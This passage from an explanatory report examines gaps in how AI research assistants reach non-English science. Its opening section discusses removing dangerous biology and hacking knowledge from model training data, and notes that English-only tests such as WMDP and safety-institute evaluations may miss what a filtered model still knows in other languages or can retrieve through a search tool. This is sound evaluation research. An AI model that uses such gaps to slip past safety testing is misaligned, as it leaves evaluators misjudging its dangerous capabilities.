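The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, while the rest of the new training had raised it by 57. Constantin does not report which languages the removed material was in. A single score can't show whether the removal worked equally well on English and Chinese text, both of which a Chinese company is likely to use.

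Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot published this in a launch post rather than a technical report, and that the model builds on the same base as Kimi K3. If the company removed material only from the later training, the model would have kept whatever the base had learned. Language may also matter less for hacking than for biology, because programming languages are the same everywhere.

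### Why low scores are the most affected

If a model has broad knowledge, an English question set probably misses only a small part of it. The problem is greater for a filtered model, whose developer may treat a low score as evidence of safety.

The WMDP biology questions draw on papers from PubMed, which indexes mostly English-language work. Suppose a subject contains 100 dangerous facts, 90 that appear in the English literature and 10 that appear only in other languages, and the question sets cover only the 90. The figures below are invented and ignore guessing.

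| Model | English-literature facts known | Other facts known | Score on the English set | Share of its knowledge that the set misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 72 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 80% | 6% |
| Filtered in English only | 9 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 10% | 36% |

The filtered model is still much safer than the unfiltered one because it has learned 14 facts instead of 77, but its developer would see only nine of the 14. If the filter and the question set both come from the English literature, both miss facts published only in other languages, so the test can't reveal the filter's main weakness.

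Testing in English can miss some of what a model knows even when the questions cover the right facts, because models often fail to recall in English what they learned in another language. This too is plausible but not established for dangerous subjects, because the measurements of recall across languages used harmless facts.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions on the removed subjects when given a passage containing the answer. They note that a model with a search tool would probably offer limited uplift in such cases, because people could use the search tool themselves. That argument is weaker for foreign-language sources, because a person may be unable to find or understand a document that an agent can find, read and summarise in English.

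### Translated tests and government exercises

To check whether removed knowledge is gone in every language, researchers need the same questions in several languages. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) used professionally translated chemistry exam questions as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. The researchers used 203 questions in each of English, Spanish and Portuguese to train models to lose this knowledge, then tested whether it was also gone in other languages. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduces a test of knowledge removal in 174 languages.

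Government AI institutes have tested models in several languages too, but mainly on general knowledge and safety rules. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on general-knowledge questions in 14 languages, according to NIST, the American standards agency. The exercise was a trial run for joint testing and was not meant to produce new findings about the model.

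Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a larger exercise, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The exercise tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and its benchmarks included two tests of hacking ability, according to slides from Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute.

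The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, including Japanese and Telugu, and tested safeguards against five kinds of harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's summary, safeguards were uneven across languages. Automated graders disagreed with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. In any test of dangerous knowledge with open-ended answers, a grader that misreads Japanese could make a model look more or less capable than it is, though multiple-choice questions avoid this problem.

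These exercises don't show how much models know about biological or chemical weapons in different languages. The Forum finds that existing multilingual tests concentrate on harms such as hate speech and offer limited coverage of weapons and advanced hacking.

Translating WMDP would fill only part of that gap. A Japanese version would test whether a model can answer questions in Japanese about mostly English-language research. Specialists who read Japanese would have to write new questions from Japanese research to test what the model learned from it. The Forum warns that few people have both the language and the expertise. It also warns that outside translators or translation services could leak sensitive questions, and that export controls may limit who can see them.

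Researchers could measure the comparison-group effect without using dangerous topics or a language model. They could give people who read both English and Japanese a hard but harmless research task with useful sources in both languages, and randomly assign half of them to search only in English. If 10 per cent of the English-only group and 20 per cent of the other group succeeded, as in the invented uplift example, about 200 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

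## What would bring non-English science into AI-assisted research?

The biggest improvement would probably come from getting missing records into the open indexes that assistants search. A low-priced model could now translate every non-English title and abstract in OpenAlex for less than $50,000, but it can't translate abstracts that OpenAlex doesn't have. The obstacles to adding those records are mostly permission, money and organisation.

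### Better language labels

OpenAlex has already replaced langdetect, the program that labelled so many Chinese and Russian articles as English. After Céspedes and colleagues measured the errors, OpenAlex asked some of those researchers to compare alternatives on speed as well as accuracy, because a new program would have to process more than 400 million records.

In *Sorting the Babble in Babel*, Holmberg Sainte-Marie, Kozlowski and colleagues (2025) tested seven language-detection programs on articles whose language people had checked. FastText and FastSpell were among the most accurate in most languages, and each processed all the test texts in less than half a second, compared with 38 seconds for Langdetect. OpenAlex adopted one of the recommended methods, then reviewed a sample of works whose language label had changed. The new label was right in the vast majority of cases, and in about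 three-quarters of the Danish and Norwegian mix-ups that users had reported.

The new method still relies on the catalogue record, so it will label a Chinese article as English if the record has only an English title. A list of journals and their languages would catch many such cases. In *Beyond openness*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined 734 journals that publish in Chinese and found that the old system had labelled 92 per cent of their articles as English. A list of those journals could have corrected about 1.4 million labels.

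Correct labels let a user filter by language and let researchers measure the gap, but they don't add any papers.

### Collecting the missing records

Zhang and colleagues measured OpenAlex's coverage of 1,987 core journals, which a project led by Peking University Library had selected as China's most important. OpenAlex covered 37 per cent of them. Coverage was 70 per cent in biology and 64 per cent in medicine, but only 8 per cent in literature. In the journals it covered, OpenAlex had 24 per cent of the articles. If the missing journals are similar in size to the covered ones, OpenAlex holds about 9 per cent of the core journals' articles.

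More than 94 per cent of the Chinese-language articles in OpenAlex came from its predecessor, the Microsoft Academic Graph, which closed in 2021. OpenAlex has added few since, although Chinese-language journals in the natural sciences alone published about 997,000 articles in 2023.

OpenAlex could hardly collect these articles one publisher at a time, because China's 5,211 scientific journals have 4,470 publishers, 96 per cent of which publish a single journal. It needs an organisation that already holds the records, and the two Chinese agencies that register DOIs are obvious candidates. The core journals have about 7.2 million articles with DOIs, more than four times as many as OpenAlex has from those journals. But neither agency offers its records for bulk download, as Crossref does, and their registration forms have no fields for abstracts or references. Zhang and colleagues recommend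 that companies such as Wanfang, which runs one of the agencies, act as intermediaries. One of the paper's authors works for Wanfang, but the recommendation still makes sense.

Japan shows that harvesting a national database can work. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that OpenAlex collected about 4.6 million records from IRDB, a national database of Japanese repositories, replacing 74 separate connections that had been failing. It did this under a contract, so there was outside demand for the records. Some of the records may duplicate ones OpenAlex already had, and some describe work in English.

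### Permission for machines to read

Assistants need permission to use both abstracts and full texts. The full texts of open-access papers have become easier to get because OpenAlex now gives software direct access to more than 60 million of their PDFs.

Some publishers object to the reuse of abstracts, even in English. According to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, two publishers have asked OpenAlex to remove the abstracts of papers that are not open access. CNKI's complaint against the search engine Metaso also concerned abstracts and bibliographic data.

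A connector to CNKI might be easier to negotiate than a copy of its database. Claude can already search Consensus through a connector, without Anthropic holding Consensus's records. CNKI could let foreign assistants send it questions and charge them for each search. According to Zhejiang University, CNKI's own assistant answers questions from the entire database, so CNKI already has most of the technology. It is unclear whether Chinese data rules would allow such a service.

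### What the two declarations have achieved

The Barcelona Declaration on Open Research Information, launched in April 2024, commits universities, funders and other organisations to making information about research open. More than 100 had signed by the end of that year. The Declaration's *2025 in Review* (2026) reports 30 more signatories, including the Wellcome Trust and California Digital Library. The Declaration's working groups set up a task force to negotiate open publication records, discussed how to fund services such as OpenAlex, and arranged support for smaller organisations. Three organisations, including Crossref, agreed to fund the Declaration's work for three years.

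These are sensible preparations, but the review does not report how many records have been opened in any language. Some institutions have made more concrete changes. Sorbonne University decided in 2023, before the Declaration existed, not to renew its Web of Science subscription. Leiden University publishes a university ranking based on OpenAlex. Decisions like these give more people a reason to find and report gaps in OpenAlex, and those reports then benefit AI assistants.

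The 2019 Helsinki Initiative recommends that governments, universities and funders protect national journals and support the spread of research in local languages. Kulczycki and Pölönen (2024) counted 1,043 signatories from 76 countries, and the European University Association has endorsed it. A signature expresses support for the recommendations, so the total doesn't show how many signatories have changed what they fund or reward.

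Rewards affect where researchers publish. Brasil and Waltman describe an article that one of them wrote in Portuguese for a local journal, about graduate education in one Brazilian state. No international database indexed the journal, but Brazil's evaluation system gave the article its highest score. In a country that counts only Web of Science papers, the author would have had a strong reason to choose another topic.

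### What would it cost to translate an index?

If an index held English translations of its foreign titles and abstracts, English keywords could match them. The price depends on the number of works and the length of each:

cost = works × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

OpenAlex (2026) had 477 million works in January. If 32 per cent are not in English, as Céspedes and colleagues estimated for articles from 2000 to 2020, that is 153 million works. Holmberg Sainte-Marie and colleagues found that titles average 72 characters and abstracts 1,239. If a token covers about three characters in the original language and four in English, translating a title and abstract into English takes roughly 500 tokens of input and 400 of output, allowing for instructions and longer translations. Translating only the title takes about 90 tokens of input and 25 of output.

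DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash costs 1 yuan per million input tokens and 4 yuan per million output tokens outside peak hours, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) gives the dollar prices as $0.15 and $0.60. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10.

| What the model translates | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6 Sol |
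|---|---|---|
| Titles and abstracts of all 153 million works | $48,000 | $760,000 |
| Abstracts for 52% of them, titles alone for the rest | $27,000 | $430,000 |
| Titles and abstracts of 56 million CNKI articles | $18,000 | $280,000 |

The middle row is more realistic because many records have no abstract. OpenAlex's search by meaning uses 413 million embeddings, and 197 million of them represent only a title. That search costs OpenAlex about $10,000 a month to run, and the cheaper model could translate what the index holds for less than three months of that cost. Translating the records for a million new Chinese articles a year would cost about $300.

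The estimates leave out the cost of storing and searching the translations and of paying people to check them. They also assume the model translates without long reasoning first, which would add output tokens. But many of the Chinese articles already have English abstracts and wouldn't need translating.

Missing abstracts are a bigger obstacle than the price. Holmberg Sainte-Marie and colleagues found that English, Chinese and Indonesian were the only main languages in which most OpenAlex articles had both an abstract and a journal name. Most records in the other main languages had only a title and a journal name, and most Italian records had only a title. Even when translated, a ten-word title gives a search little text to match.

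Translation would mainly help assistants that match keywords, since it hardly changed what the best dense retriever found among French abstracts. Asta, which combines keyword matching with dense retrieval, should benefit somewhat. It would benefit more from also having translated passages from the full text, but translating those would cost far more than translating abstracts.

Before paying for millions of translations, a developer should test how well the model handles technical terms, because a mistake like "multi-hand assistant" for "chiral auxiliary" can hide a paper from a keyword search. Many non-English papers come with English keywords chosen by their authors. The developer could translate a few thousand abstracts without showing the model those keywords, then count how often they appear in the translations. Some mismatches would be harmless synonyms, so a specialist would need to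 read a sample. With separate counts for each language and field, the developer could see where a more expensive model is worth the money.

### Can models screen and extract data from foreign papers?

Systematic reviewers screen papers for relevance, then extract data from those they keep. Many reviews exclude non-English papers because the team lacks money or people who can read them, so a model that could do both tasks in other languages would remove a common reason for the exclusion.

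There is little evidence on this, and it is old. In *Can large language models replace humans in the systematic review process?*, Khraisha, Put and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on documents for a review of how refugees in long-term displacement raise their children. The model screened 300 titles and abstracts and 150 full texts, and extracted data from 30 documents. The non-English documents were in Arabic, French, Italian and Urdu, and the paper reports one combined result for all four languages.

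| Task | Peer-reviewed papers in English | Documents in the four other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Screening titles and abstracts, accuracy | 67% | 88% |
| Screening full texts, accuracy | 69% | 96% |
| Extracting data, share of available items found | 75% | 36% |

GPT-4's apparent advantage at screening in other languages is misleading because the researchers balanced the English sample between relevant and irrelevant papers, whereas the non-English titles and abstracts included only about one relevant study for every 20 irrelevant ones. A program that rejected every non-English record at that stage would have been 95 per cent accurate. The high score for full texts has a similar explanation, although GPT-4 kept every relevant study at that stage.

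More worryingly, GPT-4 extracted only about a third of the available data from the non-English documents, half its rate for English papers. The sample was tiny, and only one person extracted the data used to check GPT-4's output. But an assistant that misses two-thirds of the data in an Urdu report could cite it and still leave out its main result.

Later models also made many mistakes in English. *Large language models streamline automated systematic review* (2025) reports that most of the models tested kept more than 80 per cent of the relevant abstracts but rejected only around 30 per cent of the irrelevant ones. GPT-4 extracted data with about 80 per cent accuracy.

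Current models are probably much better at reading non-English papers. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen3.6 all the evidence for a question, it answered almost as well from most translated documents as from English ones. But those questions had short answers, and data extraction often means finding dozens of numbers in tables. A useful new test would compare the data a model extracts from published papers in ten languages with the data two native readers extract from each paper, and report the model's errors by language.

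### More papers written in English

Researchers can also close part of the gap themselves by writing in English, which AI has made easier. In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in more than two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024, before and after ChatGPT came out.

| Authors' countries | 2021–2022 | 2023–2024 |
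|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 5.7% | 17.1% |
| Non-English-speaking | 3.8% | 19.3% |

The shares for the earlier period are probably mostly false alarms, since few scientists had such tools then. Liu and colleagues found that the share rose by 2 percentage points more in non-English-speaking countries than in English-speaking ones, after allowing for other differences between the papers. The increase was 10.2 points in China but only 3.5 in the Netherlands, where people speak excellent English. It was also larger among corresponding authors with fewer publications or citations, and at lower-ranked institutions.

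Liu and colleagues think AI tools could make science more equal, because the people who face the greatest barriers are adopting them fastest. Scientists whose use of AI grew most also tended to publish slightly more, especially in non-English-speaking countries. But the study doesn't show how many of the papers would otherwise have appeared in Chinese or Portuguese. Many of these scientists may already have been writing in English and now write faster.

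If AI leads researchers to switch to English, assistants will find their new papers more easily. Most older papers will stay in their original languages because their authors will never rewrite them, so fields that depend on old observations, such as ecology, would benefit least.

The main objection is that publishing more in English could weaken science in other languages. The Helsinki Initiative calls the infrastructure for publishing in national languages fragile and says multilingualism sustains locally relevant research. If the best Brazilian nursing researchers stop writing in Portuguese, Portuguese-language journals lose their strongest papers, and nurses who don't read English lose access to that work. Brasil and Waltman warn that researchers may also drop local topics of little interest to international journals.

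AI weakens this objection somewhat, because a researcher can now publish in Portuguese and add an English version at little cost. For most local research, that seems better than switching to English entirely, because the journal keeps the paper, local readers can use it, and people searching in English can find it. The author still has to check the translation, and databases need to link the two versions so that they don't count as separate studies.

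### How to search beyond English

Users can follow these steps without waiting for better indexes. The steps take perhaps an afternoon for each language and matter most for questions about particular places, species, laws or traditional treatments.

1. Choose two or three languages according to where the subject is found and who studies it. A question about wetlands in Argentina calls for Spanish, and one about abandoned rice fields calls for Japanese. For a widely tested drug, Chinese is a good choice because so many trials appear only in Chinese databases.

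2. Take search terms from authors who write in the language. Find a few relevant papers that have an English abstract, then copy their keywords in the original language. A model can suggest more, but check each one in a national database to see whether it brings up papers on the subject. A literal translation may be a term that nobody in the field uses, like *remediación* in Spanish research on e-reading.

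3. Search at least one national or regional database directly, using the table below.

4. Tell the assistant which languages to search and give it the terms. Upload the papers you found yourself, since it may not be able to reach them.

5. Ask the assistant to quote the original sentence or table cell for every important number. Compare the digits yourself, and ask someone who reads the language to check any result that would change your conclusion.

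| Language | Places to search |
|---|---|
| Chinese | CNKI, Wanfang |
| Japanese | J-STAGE, CiNii |
| Korean | KISS, KoreaScience |
| Spanish | Dialnet, SciELO, Redalyc |
| Portuguese | SciELO, Redalyc |
| French | HAL, Érudit |
| Russian | eLIBRARY.RU |

The finished review should name the assistant, the databases, the date and the languages of the search terms. It should also give the number of papers used in each language and say which ones the author read only as abstracts or in machine translation. Two sentences can be enough: "We searched in English and Spanish on 5 December 2026, using Elicit, SciELO and Dialnet, and read six Spanish papers in machine translation. We did not search in Portuguese."
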